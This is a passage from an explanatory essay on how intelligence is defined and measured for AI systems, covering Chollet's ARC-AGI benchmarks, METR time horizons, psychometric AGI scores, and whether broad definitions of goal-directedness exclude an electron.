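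One can therefore state the argument using "intelligence" in a single sense, as skill at finding means across virtually all domains. Müller and Cannon can still deny that, in a machine, this skill is compatible with every possible goal. But they would then be objecting that a premise is false, not that the argument equivocates. To support that objection, they would need something like Häggström's three claims about morality. It isn't enough that people sometimes revise their goals, because they may be revising plans that serve a deeper wish, or may never have had a single final goal.

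Häggström's claim that all intelligence is instrumental is less convincing. His evidence is that he can't think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. But almost any activity, including choosing new goals, serves some goal if described suitably, so the claim makes "instrumental" so broad that it rules out very little. His argument doesn't need this claim, since it works as long as the ability to find means to a goal is enough to make a machine dangerous.

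His argument that goals are stable also assumes that the AI has a definite final goal and judges everything by it. He concedes that this is slightly circular. Engineers might instead build a machine with several vague and conflicting aims, as people have, and its goals could change as it thought about them, not necessarily for the better. The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so we can't use it to predict which goals a real machine will have or keep.

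Häggström ends by saying that nobody can be certain of the three moral claims, so the risk is greater than zero. That is true but weak, since many dangers that people sensibly ignore also have a risk above zero. He puts the risk of an AI catastrophe in the next hundred years at around 10 percent, but he bases this figure on a separate book. The first premise also needs its own evidence, and it is stronger than necessary, because there would be a risk even if there were only a chance of humans losing control.

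### Too broad, or used in two senses

These critics make two objections. Hanson and XiXiDu mainly object that "intelligence" covers too much to explain or predict anything. Vinding, Müller and Cannon object that its meaning changes partway through an argument. A word can have either fault without the other. For example, "bank" has two fairly narrow meanings, but an argument that switches from the river sense to the financial sense will still fail.

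A broad concept can support predictions. Every stone, planet and person has mass, and physicists can predict a great deal from it because they can measure it and know laws that connect it with force and motion. Someone who uses a broad definition of intelligence to forecast growth needs something similar, such as a measured trend or a known cause of improvement. Without that, a writer has given no reason to expect growth, even if they always use "intelligence" in the same sense and apply it to electrons as readily as to people.

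When a word changes meaning during an argument, the remedy is to replace it with what it stands for each time it appears. Gloor's argument then becomes that machines will have much better cognitive abilities and will therefore be much better at achieving goals. This is clearly not true by definition. Whether it is true depends on such things as how much energy the machines can get, who owns the factories and how well everyone else is equipped.

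## Narrower definitions that can be measured

Some researchers respond to these problems by defining something narrower than intelligence in general, such as how quickly a system learns an unfamiliar game, and saying how to measure it. The result is an operational definition, or close to one, so people can use a measurement when they argue about claims of growth. Some of these definitions are about learning and adapting, and others compare machines with people.

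### Skill that developers can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that his field has mostly measured skill, which is how well a system does a task, when it should have measured intelligence, which is the process of acquiring skill. In people, skill is evidence of intelligence. Someone who plays chess well must have learned it and could probably learn other things too, but we can't infer the same about a chess program. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without the whole range of human reasoning that many researchers in the 1970s believed a machine would need to play well. Its builders learned little that applied beyond similar board games.

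Chollet says developers can "buy" skill either by writing their own knowledge of the task into the program or by supplying more training data. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and handle every new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough stored situations it would play superbly, but it still couldn't play anything else. Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play. It beat top human players, though only at a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of the public getting access to it, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

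Chollet therefore defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, which is how much skill a system gains on new tasks relative to what it knew beforehand and what it experienced while learning. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much we value each one. Chollet measures the last three quantities with Kolmogorov complexity, as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task:

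- *Priors* are the part of the solution that the system already contains when it starts.
- *Experience* is the relevant information that the system receives during training, counting only what is new to it.
- *Generalization difficulty* is the part of the solution that is still missing if one has the system's starting state and the shortest program that fits the training examples.

Generalization difficulty is the least familiar of these. Suppose a learner sees two points on a line, one at −0.75 labeled "false" and one at 0.15 labeled "true". The shortest rule that fits labels positive numbers "true" and all others "false". If the test contains a point at −0.1 that should be labeled "true", this rule fails. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The shortest rule leaves out information that the learner needs for the test. When the shortest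 rule passes the test unchanged, the difficulty is zero and the learner gets no credit for passing.

Suppose two learners fully master a task whose generalization difficulty is 0.6 for each of them, and both have priors of 0.1. The first needed experience of 0.2 and scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second needed 0.5 and scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1. They are equally skilled at the task, but by this measure the first learner is twice as intelligent on it.

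Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's Υ. Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet doesn't want a scale for every possible mind. According to the No Free Lunch theorem, any two optimization methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight, so a learner can only be good at some kinds of problem. People, for example, are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when they look for the longest route, they do worse than the crude rule of always going to the farthest point. Chollet concludes that a measure of intelligence needs a stated range of tasks, and he chooses the tasks that people can learn. His definition then applies to any system that can attempt those tasks, but not to a flatworm or to an alien mind whose abilities don't overlap with ours.

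Like Yudkowsky's division by resources, the definition has no direct connection to what a system can do, since a very slow learner could still become a superintelligence. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficiency at learning, but accepts that this efficiency is one manifestation of it.

### The ARC puzzles

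Chollet's practical substitute for the formula is a collection of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle has about three pairs of coloured grids on average, and usually one more grid whose match is missing. In one puzzle, the rule is to extend a diagonal line across the grid and make it rebound when it hits a red obstacle. The solver has to infer the rule from the pairs and then draw the missing grid from scratch, including its height and width. An attempt fails if even one square is wrong, but the original rules allow three attempts.

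This design controls the formula's denominator without calculating it. Every solver gets the same few examples, which limits experience. The puzzles limit the advantage of prior knowledge by using no words or learned symbols and relying only on ideas that people seem to be born with, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and that shapes can be inside one another. Chollet also kept some puzzles private so developers couldn't solve them in advance and write the answers into a program.

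ARC-AGI has had three versions so far. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains what each one changed, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest contest's results, which came out on December 4.

| Version | What the solver faces | Best contest scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Grid puzzles that take a person about 30 seconds | About 20% in 2020, 53.5% in 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same format, but with several steps or rules to combine; about 300 seconds | 24% in 2025, 91.25% in 2026 |
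| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Small games with no instructions and no stated goal | 72.56% in 2026 |

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player sees a grid, presses one of a few keys or clicks on a square, and sees what changes. The player has to discover what the keys do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many moves this takes compared with the median for human testers. Trying everything therefore lowers the score, but thinking between moves does not.

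In March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% in the standard setup, for about $26,000, and 99.9% in another setup, for about $19,000. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. Astra's notes recorded each game's rules, coordinates and planned moves in its own shorthand. The other setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Switching reasoning off in the standard setup lowered Astra's score to 35.2% and raised the cost to nearly $50,000, presumably because it spent longer on unproductive moves.

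Human testers cost much less. ARC Prize paid them $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. They attempted about nine games per session, so the base pay was about $12.78 a game. The energy a person's brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

Contest entries have to run on limited hardware, so they show what is possible for less money. The 2025 winner spent 20 cents per puzzle, according to ARC Prize. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an openly available language model that ran without internet access. It scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, using four graphics processors for twelve hours, and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's, using one for nine hours. Accuracy alone does not measure efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of earlier systems,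 found that some with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

The software around a model affects its score about as much as the model does. Faisal reports that in December, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the more generous setup and 70.3% with the standard one, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but did badly at these simple-looking games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its score tripled once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history. The low score was partly a result of the model repeatedly losing its earlier reasoning.

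### Has anyone bought the score?

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By ARC-AGI-3's measure, it learns these games more efficiently than people do. But Chollet's formula also divides by priors. Move counts cover only what happens inside the game, so they can't show how much of Astra's success came from what it had learned in training.

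Evidence suggests that earlier versions of ARC-AGI had this problem. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, it gave the model puzzles as bare numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or saying which colour each number stood for. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC-AGI does. The foundation infers that the training data contained a good deal of ARC material. A developer could go further by having a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successful ones. The model would then gain skill through training on similar puzzles, even though the private ones stayed secret. The foundation responds by making private tasks less like the public ones, and it tried to make each ARC-AGI-3 game different from existing video games and from the other games in the set.

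The puzzles may also be too specialized. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC-AGI may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. An entry in the 2026 contest supports this warning. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard after training from scratch. Few people would expect such a model to do much besides ARC puzzles. In 2019, Chollet suggested that a program that solved ARC at the human level could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, though he called this highly speculative. The score alone doesn't establish such an ability. One would have to test the same system on other tasks.

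### Adapting with too little

The computer scientist Pei Wang also bases a definition of intelligence on adaptation but doesn't tie it to human tasks. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while it has insufficient knowledge and resources. The system's memory and processing power are finite, tasks can arrive at any moment and need an answer in time, and some will be of kinds it has never encountered.

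A doctor with ten minutes to treat an unfamiliar illness is in this position. A program that sorts lists doesn't qualify, however fast it runs, because it has everything it needs and follows the same procedure every time. AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, doesn't qualify either, because it has unlimited computing power. Wang's definition can apply to animals, people and machines, and it excludes much ordinary software. But it has no unit or standard test, so it can't by itself show that one system is twice as intelligent as another, or that machines improved last year.

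Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin replied in a 2020 commentary that success at tasks should count for more. Of two navigators in unknown waters, one might revise the chart constantly and run aground, while the other revises it less and reaches port. If intelligence is purely a matter of adapting, the shipwrecked navigator might be the more intelligent one, which seems wrong. Someone who sides with Wang could answer that the successful navigator may have started with a better chart, which is Chollet's point about priors. Which view is right depends on the purpose. Prior knowledge should be discounted when judging a learning method, but not when forecasting what a machine will do.

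### Passing for a person

The older approach is to compare machines with people. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game, now called the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The test applies only to systems that can hold a conversation, and it rewards a machine for imitating people, so a machine that multiplies large numbers instantly will reveal that it isn't a person. Chollet calls the test a red herring for AI research because it relies on unreliable judges who have no clear definition of what they are looking for. He adds that Turing meant the game mainly as a device in a philosophical argument.

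Machines can now pass the Turing test. In an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025, judges had five-minute conversations with a person and with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to play a humanlike character. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. This is an achievement in conversation, but it doesn't show how well the machine reasons, remembers or learns.

### Ten human abilities

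A more detailed comparison comes from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". To measure this, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. It takes ten broad abilities from the theory and gives each one 10% of the total score.

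| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4% | 4% |
| Seeing | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The test items are often easy for people, such as the common-sense question "Does making a sandwich take longer than baking bread?" The zeros for storing memories mean that neither model could reliably retain new experiences, for example by recalling a film or sticking to a user's corrections over time. Both models are now old, so the scores show how uneven AI was in 2025 rather than what current systems can do.

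The profile is more useful than the total, because the total depends on the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted for 20% and the other seven abilities made up the rest, GPT-5 would score 74%. If storing memories counted for half of the total and the other nine abilities made up the other half, it would score 32%. As *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes, the total is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. This may not hold in practice, because an assistant that forgets every instruction overnight is still unreliable even if it gets better at calculus.

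Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, and they say that the score doesn't directly predict automation. Researchers can give the tests to a machine that handles text, images and sound, but not to an octopus or a stock market. Chollet's warning applies here too. Psychologists know what a good score implies about a person because they have tested many people and tracked what those people did later. We can't assume that the same score implies the same things about a machine that reached it in another way.

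*Defining Intelligence* (2024), by the psychologists Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai, gives humans and machines matching definitions. It defines human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve novel goals through perception and thought, and artificial intelligence as an artificial system's maximal capacity to achieve novel goals through computation. The word "novel" matters most, because if a model has trained on thousands of questions like those in an exam, Gignac and Szodorai would count its good mark as achievement or expertise rather than intelligence, as they would for a student who had crammed. They also want people who test machines to adopt the standards of psychological testing, such as checking that a test gives consistent results and measures what it is meant to measure.

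"Maximal" means the best that a system can do under suitable conditions, which suggests that 99.9% is a better estimate of GPT-6 Astra's capacity at ARC-AGI-3 than 62.7%. The proposal is narrower than Legg and Hutter's because it covers only people and artificial systems. Its main difficulty is the practical one of establishing that a task is novel to a model whose training data included much of what people have written.

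### How long the task takes a person

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an AI can complete. METR first estimates how long a human expert takes to do each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has an AI attempt the tasks and fits a curve that gives the AI's probability of success at each task length. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which that probability is 50%.

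*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026. This means the model has about an even chance of completing a software task that would take a human expert 12 hours. The figure doesn't measure how long the model worked or how well it does on tasks outside the set. If the odds of success halved each time the task doubled in length, the model would complete 80% of 3-hour tasks, 67% of 6-hour tasks and 33% of 24-hour tasks. An employer who needed an 80% success rate could then give it only tasks of up to 3 hours.

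The estimate was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long and had guessed the human time for many of them. It later added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November, after METR had added much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The pace has surprised even people who study it. In January, Cotra's median forecast for task length at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with only a 20% chance of more than about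 40.

This is a measured trend with a unit, the kind of evidence whose absence Hanson pointed out in his betterness argument. The trend also looks more robust than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis of METR's data while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's figures for those times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of a 40-hour week would then become 17 hours or 92 hours.

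However, a time horizon can double steadily without ability growing steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model that advances from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks has therefore improved much less than one that advances from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both horizons grew tenfold.

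The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. METR (2026) found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen. Models have also done poorly at some work that calls for judgement. In November, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's staff had asked models to design new tests for AI and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR's measure can be used for any AI system that can follow instructions and use a computer, but a forecast based on it applies only to tasks like METR's.

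### Whose tasks count

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and Leif Hancox-Li argue in *Making Intelligence* (2023) that the choice of tasks always expresses values. Critics of IQ tests have long made this point, arguing that test designers decide which performances count as intelligence and tend to pick those their society rewards. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li think that designers of AI benchmarks are in the same position, that a value-neutral benchmark is impossible, and that designers should document the values behind their choices.

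Chollet would agree with much of this. His formula contains an explicit weight for how much we value skill at each task, and he calls the value of one range of tasks over another "entirely subjective". The weights in *A Definition of AGI* are also a matter of judgment, and GPT-5 is three-quarters or one-third of the way to general intelligence depending on what one thinks matters. METR's tasks are largely ones that technology companies pay for, and today's systems would rank very differently on a measure based on looking after small children.

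Choosing the tasks and their weights involves value judgments. Once they are chosen, whether machines can do the tasks and whether they are getting better at them are matters of fact. The criticism is most damaging when someone gives the result a name like "general intelligence" as if no choice had been involved. People who want to test Good's argument also choose tasks that reflect an interest, but they can state that interest, because the argument depends on whether machines can design better machines.

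### At the ceiling

A score of 100% still shows that a system can do what the test requires. GPT-6.2 Astra's result, for example, shows that a machine can work out an unfamiliar game without instructions. But a test, like Bridgman's pressure gauges, can't measure anything beyond its range, so its designers need a new one once systems get full marks.

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just the use of known ones. The foundation says the gap between AI and human-level intelligence is "definitionally a moving target". To some researchers this looks like the old habit of changing the standard whenever a machine meets it. Chollet quotes the writer Pamela McCorduck, who observed that whenever a computer did something clever, many critics replied that it wasn't thinking. Chollet answers that the intelligence in such cases belonged to the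 programmers, who had worked out how to play chess or draughts and written it down. That is a good answer about Deep Blue, but it's less convincing about a system that works out the rules of a new game and wins in half as many moves as a person.

A harder test is legitimate if it covers something the old one left out. ARC Prize concedes that its games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals, and it never claimed that a perfect score would prove that AGI had arrived. But it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Most people seldom come up with a genuinely new idea. If ARC-AGI-4 requires more such ideas than an ordinary person could produce, a machine could fail it and still meet the definition.

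Measuring superintelligence requires a scale that continues above the human level, and few of these measures have one. The score in *A Definition of AGI* stops at 100%, which represents the level of a well-educated adult. Counting the moves needed to win a game goes a little further, since a machine can need fewer than a person, but every game has a minimum. METR's time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but it relies on people doing the tasks first, or on someone's estimate of how long they would take. Few testers will spend ten years on a problem, and a problem that no person has solved has no human completion time to record.

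## Whether a broad definition can exclude an electron

An electron is a good test case for a definition of intelligence because hardly anyone would call it intelligent, yet it reliably ends up in one particular state. ARC puzzles and METR's software tasks exclude it because it cannot attempt them. Whether a definition meant for any kind of system excludes it depends on what the definition counts as having and pursuing a goal. Applying such definitions to a thermostat, a bacterium, the chess program Stockfish, a stock market and a person shows what else they include or exclude.

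### Scoring an electron

An electron in an atom can occupy only certain energy states. In cold, dark surroundings it drops to the lowest state, gives off the lost energy as light, and stays there. Real atoms have infinitely many states, but suppose one has 1,024, and that we call lower energy the electron's preference. The electron ends up in the top-ranked state out of 1,024, so its optimization power is log₂(1,024 ÷ 1) = 10 bits. The robot with ten switches got the same score, and so would a person who found the best of 1,024 flats to rent. A thermostat that keeps a room at one of 32 possible temperatures gets only 5 bits.

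One can object that the electron scores 10 bits only if the baseline is a random choice of state, and ordinary physics doesn't work like that. In a gas of separate hydrogen atoms at room temperature, practically every electron is already in the lowest state. With that as the baseline, the electron's outcome was almost certain, so it scores about 0 bits.

But people obey ordinary physics too. To credit a person with an outcome, we have to imagine the same situation without them and ask what would have happened. This works for the robot, because the switches would still be in some setting without it. It doesn't work for the electron, because removing the electron also removes the thing that would be in a high or low state.

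Chis-Ciure and Levin's search efficiency, which compares a system with a random walk, is even more favorable to the electron. If the 1,024 states are the rungs of a ladder, an electron that starts at the top and drops one rung at a time takes 1,023 steps to reach the bottom. A random walker that goes up or down with equal probability takes 1,023² steps on average, or about a million. The electron is therefore 1,023 times as efficient and scores log₁₀(1,023), or about 3.0, compared with 2.2 to 2.3 for the amoeba that followed a chemical gradient to its food.

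The electron's score depends largely on its surroundings being cold. In extremely hot surroundings, it would jump to a higher energy level about as often as it fell to a lower one, so it would behave like the random walker and score 0.

Legg and Hutter's measure gives the electron a low score, but not zero. To calculate the score, we have to decide which of the electron's movements count as actions. Suppose we say that it takes the same action in every round, and we label that action "guess one head" in the game with two coins. If the coins are fair, this is the best strategy, and the electron wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, it keeps making the same guess even when another would win more often. The formula also includes environments that reward every action, so no agent can score zero. A learning program would normally score far higher, but the formula doesn't set a minimum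 score for counting as intelligent.

Yudkowsky's full definition, efficient cross-domain optimization, does better at excluding the electron, since the electron optimizes only its own energy. But the cross-domain requirement also counts against the chess engine Stockfish, which Yudkowsky and Soares later used as an example of intelligence.

### Treating a system as if it had goals

All the scores depend on treating lower energy as something the electron prefers. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for when this is justified. To predict what something will do, we can take the *physical stance* and apply the laws of physics to its parts, or take the *intentional stance* and treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The intentional stance is appropriate when it helps us predict.

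Rich Sutton uses this idea to complete McCarthy's definition of intelligence, which mentions goals but doesn't explain what having one means. As Matuschak summarises it, Sutton counts a system as goal-seeking if its outcomes are more useful than its mechanisms for understanding it. For someone living in a house, the most useful way to understand the thermostat is as trying to keep the rooms warm. For a technician repairing it, thinking about the wiring is more useful. The thermostat therefore has a goal for the resident but not for the technician.

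By this test, a physicist has little reason to give an electron a goal. "It wants the lowest state" correctly predicts where the electron will end up, but not how long the drop will take or what colour the emitted light will be. Quantum mechanics predicts all three. A chemistry student who hasn't learned quantum mechanics may still find it helpful to think of electrons as wanting to be in low states, in which case the electron passes the test for that student.

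The test can also exclude too much. Anyone with Stockfish's code and a fast enough computer can work out its next move without mentioning that it is trying to win. An observer who could do the same for a human brain would not need to mention the person's goals. If all that mattered were whether mentioning goals is useful to the observer, people would stop being intelligent once someone understood them well enough.

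### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice of stance into a calculation. They call a system a *device* if we describe it by rules for responding to inputs, and an *agent* if we describe it by a goal for which it usually takes the best action. An observer records the system's behaviour and works out how probable it would be under each kind of description. If both start with even odds, then

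probability of an agent = P(behaviour given an agent) ÷ [P(behaviour given an agent) + P(behaviour given a device)].

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible goals or rules, so a description gains little support if it fits only because someone chose a very particular goal or rule.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle chooses each move from its last move and whatever is in front of it. As an agent, it heads for one of the balloons. Their results correspond to these odds:

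| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The slow trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and simple rules would be unlikely to lead there by accident. When the triangle followed the walls, the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explained its path far better than a desire to avoid walls did.

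The method gives sensible answers for several of the six systems. Orseau and colleagues discuss a falling stone. A goal explains its motion badly, because wanting to reach the ground doesn't explain why the stone's path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanism, "if it is too cold, start heating", is about as simple as the goal, "keep the room near the chosen temperature". The Go program AlphaGo contains a network whose mechanism is extremely complicated and includes a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but the description "it wants to win at Go" is short. The same is true of the chess program Stockfish.

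An electron resembles the stone. An agent that wanted to be in the lowest energy state would go there at once, but an excited electron stays in a higher state for a random length of time before it drops. The goal-based description has to count every moment of that delay as a mistake, while the physical description gives the probability of a drop at each moment. If the observer records only the final state, the two descriptions fit equally well, so whether the definition excludes the electron depends on how closely someone observes it.

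Orseau and colleagues accept that their answer depends on the observer. In their view, any physical system can be described either way, and the calculation shows only which description makes more sense given what the observer already assumes.

Those assumptions can matter a good deal. If we give shorter descriptions more weight, we can always turn an agent into a device by adding a program that works out the best action for its goal. This program has a fixed length, so the agent description can never gain more than a fixed advantage, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting the time a program takes to run. But their formula doesn't count the time agents spend planning, so everything may look like an agent. To correct this, they propose giving agents less weight at the start. The size of that reduction is a choice, and it could decide a case as close as the thermostat's.

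### Twitching robots and bottle caps

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that a seemingly simpler requirement, that a system maximize a utility function, excludes nothing. A utility function is the set of numbers that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assigns to outcomes. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out the argument that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximizing a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed.

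The first step, that any behavior maximizes some utility function, is easy to prove. If a robot twitches at random, we can list everything it does and define a utility function that gives 1 point whenever the robot does what is on the list and 0 otherwise. The robot then gets the highest possible score. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* accepts this point about a twitching creature, but argues that the coherence theorems still give a reason to expect systems to become more goal-directed. That claim is about how agents change, so it doesn't help us decide whether something is an agent now.

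A natural repair is to allow only simple utility functions. This excludes the robot, whose function is as long as the list of its twitches and adds no information to it. It doesn't exclude the electron, whose supposed preference, lower energy, takes two words to state. To exclude the electron, we also have to compare its utility function with the physical description, which is just as short and predicts more.

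Another AI researcher, Daniel Filan, proposed two cases that cause trouble for definitions based on a system's effects. One is a bottle cap. Water is much more likely to stay in a bottle with a cap on, so the cap seems to optimize for keeping it there. Comparing descriptions helps here, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" explains the cap completely. The other case is a person's liver. If it stopped working, its owner would soon earn nothing, and it is hard to think of anything the liver could do that would increase their bank balance more than what it does already. A liver is also too complicated to dismiss as a simple object, yet it clearly isn't trying to make money. Filan concluded that a good definition would have to depend on how a system works inside.

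*The ground of optimization* offers a different solution to Filan's cases. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points to a small set of targets, even when disturbed. The system includes both the optimizer and what it optimizes, so we no longer have to imagine the world without the electron. But the electron now easily qualifies, because it reaches the same state from 1,024 starting points and drops back if a flash of light raises it to a higher energy level.

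*Defining optimization* accepts this kind of result. It counts any system that settles into a particular state as an optimizer, but treats agents as the more interesting class. This is consistent, but the question then becomes what makes something an agent.

### Finding another way

William James defined intelligence as having a fixed goal and variable means of reaching it. This definition looks more likely to exclude an electron, because an electron seems to have only one way of reaching its lowest state.

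An electron can reach the same end by more than one means. In hydrogen, an electron in the state that physicists label 2p drops to the lowest state in about 1.6 billionths of a second by emitting a single particle of light. For an electron in the 2s state, the laws of physics nearly rule out this route, so the electron usually reaches the lowest state by emitting two particles at once, which takes about an eighth of a second on average.

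However, the slow route is open to the electron at the same rate whether or not there is a faster one, so the block on the usual route isn't why the electron takes it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses a test from Kenton and colleagues that captures the difference: an agent would change its policy if it knew that its actions affected the world differently.

Suppose an electrician mistakenly connects a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. The thermostat will go on making a cold room colder, while a person would soon notice and change the setting. The bacterium *E. coli* does better than the thermostat in some ways, since it can switch to digesting lactose when it runs out of glucose. But it also swims towards some chemicals that resemble food but that it can't digest, and it doesn't learn to ignore them. Stockfish finds a new plan when its opponent blocks the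 old one, but only within chess. A stock market can respond to a drought in one country by raising the share prices of farms in another, because traders notice the drought.

This test excludes the electron for a good reason, but it doesn't sharply classify everything else, because a system may find new ways to deal with one kind of obstacle and not another.

### A minimum capacity

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, also want a threshold. They treat intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks, and point out that a rock doesn't play tennis at all, rather than playing it extremely badly. This is a sensible objection to giving the electron a low score at chess or the coin game. But the electron can settle into its lowest state, so to exclude it we also have to say that settling isn't a task.

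Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes a numerical requirement. Intelligence density is

log₂(number of independent outputs) ÷ length of the system's description in bits,

where two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to predict the other. A river scores almost zero. If the ground slopes at 31 degrees instead of 30, the water still flows downhill in almost the same way, so Choi counts a vast range of inputs as producing essentially one output. The electron would score almost zero for the same reason.

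Density alone doesn't separate intelligent systems from others. A single logic gate has two possible outputs and a description of about 4 bits, so it scores 0.25. A human brain may score lower at any particular task because its description is so long. Choi therefore adds that a system *knows* a subject only if it can produce an unlimited number of independent outputs from a description of fixed length.

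A multiplication table for single digits, for example, has 100 entries and takes about 700 bits, and it has to grow to cover larger numbers. The method children learn at school needs only that table and about 100 bits of rules for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length. For two numbers of *n* digits, its density is about 6.6*n* ÷ 800, which is 0.017 for two-digit numbers, more than 8 for thousand-digit ones, and keeps rising as the numbers get longer. By this standard, Choi counts a chess engine that can handle boards of any size, a large language model and a human brain as knowing their subjects.

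The weak point is the choice of outputs. If we measured the river's slope and speed to a hundred decimal places, the speed would carry a great deal of information about the slope, and the river would respond differently to an enormous number of slopes while obeying the same short laws. It would then look much more like the multiplication method. Choi treats "water flows downhill" as a single output, which is reasonable, but we make that choice because we already think a river isn't calculating anything. Choi does accept that the measure always depends on a chosen subject and level of description.

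### General, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive

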